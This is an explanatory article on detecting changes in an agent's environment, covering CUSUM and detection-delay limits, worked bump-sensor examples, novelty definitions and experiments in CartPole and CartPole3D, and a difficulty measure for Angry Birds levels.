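# Detecting changes in an agent's environment, and why novelty detectors are hard to compare fairly

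## What it means to notice that an environment has changed

In the study of artificial agents, novelty detection is the problem of recognizing, from observations alone, that an environment no longer behaves as it did when the agent learned about it. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model issuing commands to a computer. Engineers faced a version of this problem in factories long before such agents existed, when inspectors had to tell from measurements of a machine's products whether the machine had drifted out of adjustment. The statistics that grew out of quality control still describe what a detector can and cannot achieve.

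A delivery robot in a warehouse might learn over some weeks that a command to drive forward for one second moves it about 50 centimetres. If a cleaning crew then applies a new floor polish one night, the wheels start to slip, and the same command moves the robot 40 centimetres on one try and 48 on the next. Because the robot has no instrument that measures friction, any evidence that the floor has changed must be in its record of commands and the sensor readings that followed them.

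### State, observation, action and policy

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is everything in the environment that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed and the friction of the floor. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives an observation, which depends on the state but usually reveals only part of it. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy. Because actions move the robot, the policy also determines which observations the agent collects.

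A change can affect the transitions of this process, as the polish does, or its observations, as dirt on a camera lens does. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) defines novelties as sudden, permanent changes of either kind that occur after training and that the agent did not anticipate.

Permanence matters because two other things can look like a change. One is a momentary sensor fault, as when a wheel encoder drops a few counts, the robot appears to have moved 5 centimetres, and the next step's readings are normal. The other is ordinary randomness. Even on the old floor, a wheel sometimes slips on a crumb or a wet patch, and an agent that has learned its environment well has learned roughly how often. Polishing the floor permanently changes the odds of a slip. A single reading of 40 centimetres fits all three explanations,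 so a detector generally needs several readings, and much of the theory concerns how many.

A detector can detect only a distribution shift, meaning a change in the probabilities of the observations or transitions that the agent meets. Such a shift can occur without a change in the environment, and the environment can change without causing one. If the crew polishes only an aisle that the robot never uses, the warehouse changes without affecting the robot's data. If the robot instead goes down an old aisle that it never visited in training, its observations shift although nothing in the warehouse is different. Zollicoffer and colleagues saw this second case in a grid world, where an agent that had always crossed the map from left to right had never seen the far side of a door, and the unfamiliar view set off their detector.

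### Surprise, thresholds and false alarms

To judge whether a reading is odd, a detector needs a prediction to compare it with. Many agents have a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the past and the chosen action. Surprise is the gap between that prediction and the sensor reading that follows. It can be a simple distance. If the model predicts 50 centimetres and the sensor measures 40, the surprise is 10 centimetres. If the model gives probabilities, surprise is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An event with a predicted chance of 10% has a surprise of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

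Surprise alone is a poor signal that an environment has changed. In an unchanged environment, an event with a 10% chance still happens on about one step in ten, with a surprise of 2.3 nats each time. Some changes even lower the average surprise. Suppose a robot bumps into things on 10% of its steps, and someone clears away the clutter so that the rate falls to 2%. The average surprise per step, under the old model, drops from 0.33 nats to 0.15, because steps without a bump were already common and are now more so. An alarm that responds only to high surprise would miss this change.

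A detector is any procedure that turns observations into a score or an alarm. If it produces a score, someone has to choose an alarm threshold, the score above which the detector declares a change. They usually choose it using nominal data, which is gathered before any change. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the alarm.

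Lowering a detector's threshold shortens the delay before it catches a change but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose average shifts at reading 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, the detector caught the shift 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been crossed sooner, but on the same data it produced a false alarm at reading 112.

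To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of changed cases the detector flags against the share of unchanged cases it wrongly flags. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

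AUROC is designed to evaluate a detector without fixing a threshold, but an agent in service needs one. A detector can rank cases almost perfectly and still be useless if its designer had no way of knowing, before any change, where to set the threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to hand-set thresholds because choosing one requires at least implicit foreknowledge of the anomalies to come.

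### The CUSUM algorithm

The classic detector for a lasting change is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the mathematics of sequential decisions, traces the field back to the control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for industry in the 1920s and 1930s. A Shewhart chart tests each measurement separately, which works for large faults but is slow to detect a small lasting change, because such a change may never produce a single extreme measurement. Page's procedure instead adds up weak evidence over successive measurements.

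CUSUM needs two probability distributions, $f_0$ for observations before the change and $f_1$ for observations after it. It then runs like this:

1. Set a running total to zero: $W_0 = 0$.
2. For each new observation $x_n$, compute the log-likelihood ratio $\ell(x_n) = \ln \frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}$. It is positive if the observation is more probable after the change, negative if it is more probable before.
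3. Add this to the total, and replace any negative result with zero: $W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n))$.
4. If $W_n$ has reached the threshold $b$, declare a change. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In an unchanged environment, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average. Without the floor at zero, the total would tend to fall every hour before a change, and the evidence from a change late in the day would first have to make up for that drop. With the floor, $W_n$ equals the largest sum of evidence over all possible starting points for the change, including the empty sum, so we can run the procedure without knowing when the change happened.

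After the change the total rises, and its average gain per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

This is how strongly an average post-change observation favors "changed" over "unchanged", in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

How well CUSUM tolerates one-off sensor errors depends on the distributions $f_0$ and $f_1$. If they are normal with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1 respectively, a reading of $x$ adds $x - 0.5$ to the total. A single erroneous reading of 10 therefore adds 9.5 nats, enough to cross most practical thresholds. A single error from a yes-or-no sensor cannot raise the total that much.

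### The limit on detection delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, supplied the first theory of how quickly any detector could respond in the worst case. Let $\gamma$ be the mean number of observations between false alarms that the user insists on. As $\gamma$ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)},$$

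and CUSUM achieves it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to spotting the token at which a language model begins to make things up, explains the formula as a budget. Keeping false alarms as rare as one in $\gamma$ requires $\ln \gamma$ nats of evidence before stopping, and each observation after the change supplies $D$ nats on average. The signals in that application are rich, about 3.5 nats per token, so the floor lies between one and two tokens. The logarithm makes caution fairly cheap: going from one false alarm per thousand observations to one per million only doubles the delay.

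The easier half of the proof uses a one-sided test that adds up log-likelihood ratios from some starting point and fires if the sum reaches $\ln \gamma$. On unchanged data, the probability that it ever fires is at most $1/\gamma$. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new copy of this test at every step and raising the alarm as soon as any copy fires. Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least $\gamma$, while the copy that starts at the change needs only about $\ln \gamma / D$ observations. The harder half, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky call "rather sophisticated", is the proof that no procedure does better.

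The assumptions are strict. Observations are independent, and there is one abrupt, permanent change at an unknown time from a known $f_0$ to a known $f_1$, with a positive and finite divergence between them. Delay means the worst-case delay over all possible change times and all possible histories before the change. Several of these assumptions fail for an agent, because its successive observations depend on each other and on its actions, and it seldom knows in advance what the change will look like.

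Later theory relaxes much of this. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which replaces $f_0$ and $f_1$ with the probability of each observation given all earlier ones. Under suitable conditions the limit keeps its form, with the long-run average of the log-likelihood ratio replacing $D$. An agent's world model is the natural source of these conditional probabilities, at least for the unchanged environment. If $f_1$ is unknown but belongs to a known family, a detector can estimate it from recent data and, to first order, perform as well as if $f_1$ were known, though it has to store past observations and do more computing. An unknown change outside every family the designer considered is harder to handle, and the theory offers less help with it.

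The answer also depends on how false alarms are counted. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) caps the probability of a false alarm within a run of $T$ steps, instead of using the mean time between false alarms. The evidence term in its lower bound is then mainly $\ln T$ plus the logarithm of one over the cap. For 1,000 steps and a cap of 5%, that is 9.9 nats, against 6.9 for one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average. The bound also divides by a different quantity, which is always larger than the KL divergence. Two detectors described as having "few false alarms" may therefore meet different requirements.

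### A bump sensor

Suppose a robot's bump sensor detects at each step whether the robot has touched something. It fires on 10% of steps until someone rearranges the furniture, and on 30% afterward.

Each bump adds $\ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.099$ to the CUSUM total, and each quiet step adds $\ln(0.70/0.90) = -0.251$. After the change the average gain per reading is

$$0.30 \times 1.099 - 0.70 \times 0.251 \approx 0.154 \text{ nats},$$

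which is the KL divergence. For one false alarm per 1,000 readings the threshold is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Seven bumps in a row would reach it from zero. Two bumps lift the total to 2.2, and nine quiet steps wipe that out again. At 0.154 nats per reading, the delay comes to $6.9/0.154$, about 45 readings.

The figure of 45 is a first-order approximation. The formula omits a constant and holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and one in 1,000 is not very rare. A threshold of 6.9 also guarantees at least 1,000 readings between false alarms and typically gives more, so a designer who tuned the threshold to give exactly 1,000 would get a shorter delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee's results for a related detector indicate how large the error can be. When the probability of a false alarm was about 12%, their asymptotic formula, which includes the constant, gave a delay of 10.3 steps, while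 simulation gave 6.9 steps. When the probability was below one in 100,000, the formula gave 30.2 steps and simulation gave 27.6.

Now suppose a loose wire flips a random 30% of the readings, swapping bumps and quiet steps. The sensor then reports a bump on $0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 34\%$ of steps before the change and 42% after it. The KL divergence falls to 0.0138 nats, and the first-order delay rises to about 500 readings. The furniture has moved as before, and the detector is still CUSUM, which is exactly optimal by Lorden's worst-case criterion. Better software cannot recover the information lost through the wire, but a second sensor might provide it.

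A change's detectability is how well the best possible detector could identify the change from the available observations. It depends on both the change and the observations, and a particular detector's score measures it only indirectly.

An AUROC is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case. If each case is a single reading, the working bump sensor has an AUROC of 0.60 and the faulty one 0.54, so both look nearly worthless. If each case is a block of 45 readings, scored by the number of bumps, the working sensor reaches about 0.99 for the same change.

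### Where the agent goes

So far every reading has provided some evidence. Suppose instead that the furniture has moved in only one room, and the robot's policy puts the robot there on one step in ten. The robot still needs about 45 readings from that room, which now take about 450 steps to collect. With a policy that put it there on half its steps, it would need about 90.

This assumes that the robot knows which room it is in. If it does not, the changed readings are mixed in with the others, and the overall bump rate rises only from 10% to 12%. The divergence is then about 0.002 nats per step, and the formula gives a mean delay of roughly 3,300 steps. A detector that ignored its sensor and sounded the alarm at random, once per 1,000 steps on average, would have a mean delay of only 1,000. The first-order formula therefore no longer describes the best detector for a change this small at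 this false-alarm rate. Even so, a real alarm at that rate is hard to tell from a random one in practice.

Detection delay can also be measured from different starting points. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it from the first step at which the novelty is observable, which leaves out the time before the agent first encounters it. If they measured from the change itself, the delay would include that time, and an agent that seldom enters the affected room would look slower even with the same detector.

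Policies trained for reward can be especially bad at collecting this sort of evidence. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) uses small grid worlds in which the changes are invisible until the agent runs into them. In one, lava that is deadly during training later becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shortcut to the goal, but it looks the same as before. An agent that has learned to avoid lava walks around it, and every step of that detour matches what the agent already expects. Only some of the exploration methods Balloch tested ever found the shortcut.

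An observer that is free to choose its measurements can do much better. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) studies a monitor that must pick one of several experiments at each step, such as a low-power motion sensor or a high-power camera, and may use the better ones only for a limited fraction of the time before the change. Its algorithm runs the better sensor while the evidence total is at or above zero and the low-power one while the total is negative. After a change the total tends to climb, which keeps the better sensor running, and the detection delay stays within a constant of what using the best sensor all the time would achieve. The result assumes that every experiment carries some information about the change and that the observer knows which experiment is best, conditions that agents often don't meet. A robot that met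 both could turn back to the suspicious room as soon as its total began to rise, but a robot that maximizes deliveries has no reason to do so.

In the extreme case, the robot never enters the room that changed, so the distribution of its observations is the same before and after the change. The KL divergence between the two is zero, and no detector can find the change, however long it runs. The same is true if the walls are repainted and the robot has no camera.

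A delay of 500 steps could come from a poor detector with a good sensor, an optimal detector with a bad sensor, or a policy that rarely takes the agent where the change is. A different scoring rule might also have given a different number. Published evaluations of novelty detection, from a simulated pole balanced on a cart to language-model agents at a command line, differ in all of these respects at once. When a detector fails in one of them, the cause could therefore be the detector, the observations, the policy or the scoring rule.

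## Visible and invisible changes in CartPole

The simplest of these environments is CartPole, in which a cart slides along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with the same force, trying to keep the pole from falling over. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard version, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns one point per step. An episode, or attempt at balancing, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the center, or 500 steps have passed.

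The motion also depends on numbers that the agent never observes. They include gravity (9.8 by default), the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the force of a push (10) and any steady horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). An experimenter can edit any of them between episodes and knows exactly what changed, so CartPole is convenient for studying what an agent could have noticed.

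### World, observation and agent

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) uses CartPole to illustrate a general set of definitions. A longer version appeared in 2020, and SAIL-ON, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, funded the work. The paper distinguishes three things that people often confuse: a difference in the world, a difference in what reaches the agent, and the agent's judgment that something is different.

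The perceptual operator, $\mathcal{P}$, maps the full state of the world $w$ to an observation $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$. In CartPole, $w$ includes the four visible numbers and parameters such as gravity and push force, but $\mathcal{P}$ passes on only the four numbers. Sensors and any processing of their signals are part of $\mathcal{P}$, not the agent. A parameter that $\mathcal{P}$ leaves out may still be detectable. For example, the agent never observes gravity directly, but gravity affects how the pole's angle changes from one step to the next.

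The definitions also need a way to say how different two worlds are. Boult and colleagues use one dissimilarity function for the world, $D_w$, and another for observations, $D_o$, with thresholds $\delta_w$ and $\delta_o$. An oracle, meaning an evaluator with full access to the simulator, keeps a record $E$ of the world states the agent has been through. A new world state $\check{w}$ is then

- a world novelty if $\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$, so that it is far from everything in the record;
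- an observation novelty if $\min_{w \in E} D_o(w, \check{w}) > \delta_o$, the same test applied to what $\mathcal{P}$ lets through;
- an agent novelty if the agent assigns the observation to an internal state reserved for novel inputs, or can't assign it to any state at all.

A detector's alarm is an agent novelty. The other two kinds of novelty are facts about the situation, defined by functions the agent cannot access.

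For CartPole, a plain distance between two world states would be a poor choice of $D_o$, because the same world with a different starting angle would count as new. Boult and colleagues instead compare what happens next:

$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| F_w(\check{x}_t) - F_{\check{w}}(\check{x}_t) \right\|^2\right].$$

Here $\check{x}_t$ is an observation from a run in the new world. $F_w(\check{x}_t)$ is the next observation if the hidden parameters had their values from the old world $w$, and $F_{\check{w}}(\check{x}_t)$ is the next observation under the new values. Both steps use the same action, chosen by an agent that is optimal in the old world. The dissimilarity is the average squared error this agent would make if it kept predicting with the old physics. Two runs of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero, however they start.

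Regret measures how much a change harms an agent's performance. It is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. In CartPole, the loss at a step is 1 if the next step takes the pole or cart out of bounds and 0 otherwise. Observation regret compares the agent's action with the best choice given what it observed, while world regret is computed from the true state. The two are equal in ordinary CartPole, but they could differ if, for example, an invisible pendulum hung above the pole and sometimes hit it. If the pushes become too weak to hold up the pole, an agent that plays as well as possible still fails, but its regret is zero.

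Combining these ingredients gives the named types of novelty. They overlap, and one change often has several labels.

| Type | Definition | CartPole example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | A world novelty that is not an observation novelty | A second cart and pole, which the agent cannot observe and which never affect the first, get a heavier pole |
| Faux | An observation or agent novelty without a world novelty | A transmission error garbles the pole's angle, or the detector raises a false alarm |
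| Ignored | A world or observation novelty that the agent does not flag | The push force rises from 10 to 12 and the agent has no detector |
| Managed | A world novelty that causes the agent almost no regret | The push force rises to 12 and the agent balances as well as before |
| Nuisance | A novelty for which world regret and observation regret clearly disagree | The second pole gets heavier, and the evaluator counts failing to report it as a loss |

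The example of an unobserved second cart comes from the paper. The new pole on that cart gives $D_w > 0$ and $D_o = 0$. If the evaluator scores only balancing, the change is both managed and imperceptible. It becomes a nuisance if world regret also depends on detection, because nothing the agent observes is related to the change.

### Changes that alter predictions but not performance

Boult and colleagues then simulated an agent that assumes the wrong physics. The agent looks one step ahead, predicting the state each of the two pushes would produce, and picks the push that brings the pole closer to upright. It is non-adaptive, so it keeps using the old physics after a change. The researchers varied both the true value of a parameter and the value the agent assumed, and averaged the prediction errors over 20 starting states.

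Prediction errors grew with the gap between the true and assumed values of both push force and horizontal force. But over a reasonable range, the agent balanced the pole just as well with a wrong value for gravity, pole length or push force as with the right one, which the researchers call surprising. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the limit. A wrong value for horizontal force did lower performance, and lowered it more the further it was from the true value.

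A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right and is at rest. The simulator's standard equations of motion give these angular velocities after one step, in radians per second, where positive means the pole is falling further to the right.

| World | After a push to the right | After a push to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.277 | +0.308 |
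| Gravity 12 instead of 9.8 | −0.273 | +0.312 |
| Push force 12 instead of 10 | −0.335 | +0.366 |
| Horizontal force of 5 to the right | −0.423 | +0.162 |

Pushing right is the correct move in every row. Stronger gravity shifts the outcomes of both pushes by the same small amount, and a stronger push enlarges both outcomes roughly in proportion, so an agent that compares them still picks correctly. The horizontal force makes one push about two and a half times as effective as the other. An agent that expects the pushes to be nearly equally effective will get its corrections wrong, and Boult and colleagues point out that it should probably push against the force more often.

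All three changes are nonetheless easy to detect here because the simulator adds no noise. An agent that knows the old physics exactly needs to see only one mismatch, even one as small as 0.004 radians per second. The KL divergence is infinite in this case, so Lorden's delay formula does not apply. Detection still depends on the state. If the pole stood perfectly upright, gravity would have no effect on the next step, and the agent would have to wait for the pole to lean.

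### Why a falling reward is a poor test

In CartPole, a detector that uses only the reward, which every reinforcement learning agent already receives, can miss a change in the environment. An agent that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps earns 500 points whether the push force is 10 or 12. The two reward sequences are identical, so no test on rewards alone can tell the environments apart, but a test on observations could do it in one step.

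Some methods still use rewards to detect changes. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) trains a classifier on reward sequences to find when an environment's dynamics changed. It uses rewards because new dynamics change the agent's trajectories, which determine the rewards. But many different trajectories can produce the same rewards, and in CartPole all the successful ones do. Rewards give the method more information when they vary from step to step, as they do for a robot rewarded for its running speed.

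Testing for a drop in reward makes more sense when the drop itself is the concern, such as when an operator wants to know if a robot has started doing its job worse. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) records the rewards of an agent with a fixed policy in the original environment, then tests whether later rewards are lower, with a cap on the probability of a false alarm. By design, the test would not raise an alarm if a change in the environment made the agent's task easier.

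An agent can also detect changes by checking its predictions. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) describes a CartPole agent that must cope with unannounced changes in gravity and other physical parameters. It checks how well its existing physics models predict each transition, and applies a variant of CUSUM that fits predictors to recent data, so it needs no advance model of the change. The complete agent had a mean success rate of 83.2% across five test environments. That figure measures balancing, which also depends on the agent's memory and search for new policies, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector works on its own.

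A change that doesn't affect the current task may also matter later. A weaker push might not affect balancing but might prevent the agent from completing a later task that requires the cart to reach a mark within two seconds. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study a harder case, in which the current policy hardly uses a damaged part. They call a change dormant if the agent's trajectories have exactly the same distribution with and without it, as with the changed room that the robot never enters. To detect a dormant change before the new task arrives, the agent has to run deliberate tests. In CartPole, a sticky patch near the end of the track would be dormant for any agent that keeps the cart close to the center. The agent could detect the patch from CartPole's four numbers if the cart ever reached it.

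### Ground truth the agent cannot see

An evaluator who edits the simulator naturally labels a trial "changed" if the code changed. In the framework's terms, this places the ground truth in world space. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, give the example of a cart that changes color. An agent that receives only positions and velocities cannot detect the color change, but one that receives images might.

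The effect on a score can be large. Suppose half the changed trials in a test recolor the cart, the other half alter the push force, and the agent gets only the four numbers. The best possible detector would rank every push-force trial above the unchanged ones but could only guess on the recolored ones. Its AUROC would be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and a mediocre detector with a camera might beat it. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties, or at least to account for them in the metrics. That requires knowing which changes are nuisances, which can be hard to determine, as the 3D experiment shows.

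### A blind test in three dimensions

In CartPole3D the cart moves on a floor, and the agent can push it in four directions or leave it alone. Several blocks fly around the enclosure and sometimes hit the cart or the pole. The agent receives between 37 and 73 numbers, mostly positions and velocities. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues split into two groups at different organizations. One designed the changes and ran the tests, and the other built the agent without knowing what the changes would be.

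The experiment covered four types of change at three levels of difficulty, with 30 trials for each combination. Each trial had 200 episodes, and the first 20 to 40 were normal. The agent's detector used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The researchers recorded 64 quantities, such as speeds and prediction errors, from 3,000 normal trials and fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each. During a test, the detector scored how extreme the current values were, compared each episode's scores with those of normal episodes, and accumulated the evidence across episodes.

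*CartPole Domain*, the evaluation group's documentation, describes changes whose names match the four types. The last column of the table below gives the share of trials in which balancing performance stayed within two standard deviations of normal.

| Type | What changed | Detected | Mean delay | Balancing still normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Blocks move along a set line | 100% | 3.8 episodes | 93% |
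| Actions | Blocks start out aimed at the cart | 100% | 8.6 episodes | 46% |
| Relations | Blocks gain energy when they bounce | 3% | – | 99% |
| Interactions | The pole is attracted to the blocks | 1% | – | 98% |

The first two rows are good evidence against using reward as a proxy. A test of balancing performance would have flagged 7% of the trials with blocks on a set line and 54% of those with aimed blocks. The detector flagged every trial of both kinds, with no false alarms in any trial.

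Boult, Windesheim and colleagues classify the relation and interaction changes as nuisance novelties because they didn't affect balancing, and conclude that the system detects nearly all of the others. Over all 360 trials, the detection rate was about 51%. Unaffected balancing can't fully explain the misses, because the agent also balanced normally in 93% of the trials in the first row, and the detector detected the change in every one. Some of the missed changes were also visible to the agent. For example, when a block leaves a wall 10% faster than it arrived, the change shows up in the velocities the agent receives.

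The researchers' other explanations are more convincing. The team that built the detector had expected "relations" to mean things like a tilted floor, and "interactions" to mean collisions with the cart. It had also pooled the data from all the blocks, which could hide a pattern in any one of them. The agent also lacked the perfect model that one-step certainty depends on in the two-dimensional game. It could not reset its copy of the simulator to exactly the observed state, so its predictions were slightly wrong even in a normal world, and this error could mask a weak attraction between the pole and the blocks.

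The paper describes harder changes as smaller ones, but in the documentation the difficulty label "hard" means the largest change, with 75% of blocks aimed at the cart compared with 25% for "easy". The detection delays fit the documentation, at 15.3 episodes for easy action changes and 4.0 for hard ones, because a change can be easier to notice even when it makes balancing harder.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version that modeled each quantity with a normal distribution. It detected 72% of the agent changes and 77% of the action changes, compared with 100% for the other detector. It failed only in trials where it had raised a false alarm before the change, which ruled out a correct detection. Its delays were shorter, at 2.7 episodes for agent changes and 4.9 for action changes. The researchers attribute the difference to data that do not follow a normal distribution. That may well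 be right, but the two detectors had very different false-alarm rates, and the experiment doesn't show which would be faster at the same rate.

### How evaluators' choices affect the labels

The whole framework depends on the dissimilarity functions, their thresholds and the reference agent, all of which the evaluator chooses. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues acknowledge this, speaking of "theories" in the plural and noting that any task has infinitely many. In their CartPole examples any dissimilarity above zero counts, which works only in a simulator without noise. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, some of them the same people, later objected that the 2021 paper had introduced thresholds without explaining how to set them. Their extreme-value method supplies a threshold for the agent's detector, but the evaluation group still defined for itself what counted as a change in the world.

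Whether a change counts as an observation novelty also depends on the units. In the leaning-pole example, raising the push force to 12 gives a squared prediction error of about 0.005, while raising gravity to 12 gives about 0.00001. With a threshold of 0.001, only the new push force is an observation novelty in that state. If another evaluator measures angles in degrees and keeps the same threshold, the gravity error becomes 0.04 and both changes count. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues reject plain Euclidean distance partly because it depends on units, but their replacement still adds squared distances to squared angular velocities.

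The reference agent matters just as much. Its path determines which states enter the average, so the sticky patch on the track has a dissimilarity of zero if the agent never reaches it and a positive one if the agent drifts onto it. The choice of agent also determines whether a change appears to reduce performance. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested several learned CartPole policies with heavier poles, shorter poles and stronger gravity, over runs of up to 1,000 steps. One training method kept the pole up longest in every variant, and its advantage was especially large in the harder ones. Stronger gravity might therefore count as managed for one agent and harmful for another, although Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues found it harmless for theirs.

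Some of the people who developed the framework have defended this freedom. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) merges the separate spaces into one general space and explicitly allows a dissimilarity measure to distinguish every state or to ignore changes irrelevant to the task. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024), a book with examples including CartPole, handwriting and Monopoly, argues that each domain needs a theory matched to it. Requiring evaluators to write down $D_o$ and $\delta_o$ at least lets others check their choices. But two detection rates are comparable only if the evaluators made the same choices, or reported them fully enough for someone to recompute the labels.

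Shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee this. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, define novelty relative to an agent, as something the agent cannot derive from what it knows. They call a novelty a nuisance if it neither helps nor obstructs the task, though it may make a plan longer. A harmless change that the agent can plainly see may be a nuisance under that definition, but under the 2021 definition it is one only if world regret and observation regret disagree. The bouncier blocks of the 3D experiment are a nuisance if the evaluator counts a missed detection as a loss, and managed if only balancing counts. A detection rate that excludes nuisance novelties would therefore exclude different trials depending on which definition the evaluator used.

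## Measuring how hard a change is to detect in Angry Birds

In the CartPole3D experiment, the detector missed nearly every change to how the blocks bounced or attracted the pole. The detection rates alone could not show whether the detector was weak or the changes were hard to detect. Pinto, Xue and colleagues propose a way to measure the difficulty separately in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021). They apply it to Angry Birds, a video game in which the player uses a slingshot to launch birds at pigs sheltering among structures of wood, ice and stone.

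The changes studied here alter a physical property of an object, such as its mass, friction or bounciness, but not its appearance. A stone block that has lost its friction looks like any other stone block until something pushes it. Whether a player can detect the change therefore depends on the layout of the level. If no shot can hit the block or move it indirectly, the change is an imperceptible novelty in the sense used for CartPole, and failing to report it is not evidence that a detector is bad.

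### From a shot to a difficulty score

The measure takes the layout of one game level and a description of the change, and produces a number from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). It uses no data from players. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the targets, meaning the objects a bird can hit directly. At most two arcs lead from the slingshot to any point, a low one and a high one. An object is a target if at least one arc reaches it without first hitting something to its left.
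2. For each target, work out which other objects would move if a bird hit it.
3. Check whether the changed object would be among them, and whether it would move in a way that reveals the change.
4. Combine the results into a score, taking into account how many birds the player has.

Step 2 relies mainly on the vertical impact algorithm, which Walega, Zawidzki and Lechowski published in 2016. It starts from the block that the bird hits and works through the connected blocks, grouping them into substructures. A substructure stays up if its center of mass lies above the span between its leftmost and rightmost supports, and otherwise it falls. For example, if a plank 4 units long rests on a post at each end and a bird knocks out the left post, the plank falls because its center is 2 units from its left end and its only remaining support is near 4. With a third post slightly left of center, the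 plank would stay up because its center would lie between the two remaining posts.

Pinto and colleagues add a second algorithm for sideways effects. It estimates the bird's speed on impact and checks whether the blow destroys the target. If the target survives, a tall object tips over and a low one slides. The algorithm then finds the nearest object in the target's path and applies vertical impact to that object too.

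Step 3 depends on which property changed. A change in friction shows when a block slides but not when it drops from above. A change in bounciness shows in almost any movement, unless the bird destroys the block outright. The researchers sort movements into nine cases, such as "directly hit and slides" or "falls while rotating", and list which changes each case reveals.

For step 4 they use two formulas, one for a player who picks targets at random and one for a player who picks them intelligently. Let $T$ be the number of birds, $N_i$ the number of targets before shot $i$, and $n_i$ the number of those targets that would reveal the change. The probabilistic interaction difficulty is

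$$\text{PID} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N_i - n_i}{N_i},$$

where $k$ is the first shot for which at least one target is revealing, or $T$ if there is no such shot. The best-shot interaction difficulty, BID, assumes that the player always shoots at the "best target", the one that moves the most objects that might have changed. If the first revealing best shot is number $m$, then $\text{BID} = (m-1)/T$. If none of the best shots is revealing, BID is 1.

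### A level with three targets

Suppose a level has three birds and one stone block with unusually low friction. The player can hit only three objects: a wooden crate, a wooden post and the stone block. Fixed platforms shield everything else, including the pigs. Hitting the crate moves only the crate. Hitting the post brings down the post and a plank. Hitting the stone block makes it slide, and two small ice blocks fall off the top.

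Only one of the three targets reveals the change, so two-thirds of random first shots reveal nothing. Because a revealing target exists, the formula stops at the first shot and gives $\text{PID} = (2/3)/3 \approx 0.22$. An informed player, who knows that one object has changed but not which, shoots at the stone block because hitting it moves three objects. This first shot reveals the change, so BID is 0.

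Moving one ice block from the stone to the plank makes the post the best target, since hitting it now moves three objects and hitting the stone moves only two. The informed player wastes the first bird on the post and hits the stone with the second, so BID rises to $1/3$. PID stays at 0.22. A player who tried the three original targets in random order would need two shots on average in either arrangement, so the informed player has no advantage in the second.

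| Arrangement | PID | BID | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ice blocks on the stone | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 |
| One ice block on the plank | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Stone walled in, so that no shot moves it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

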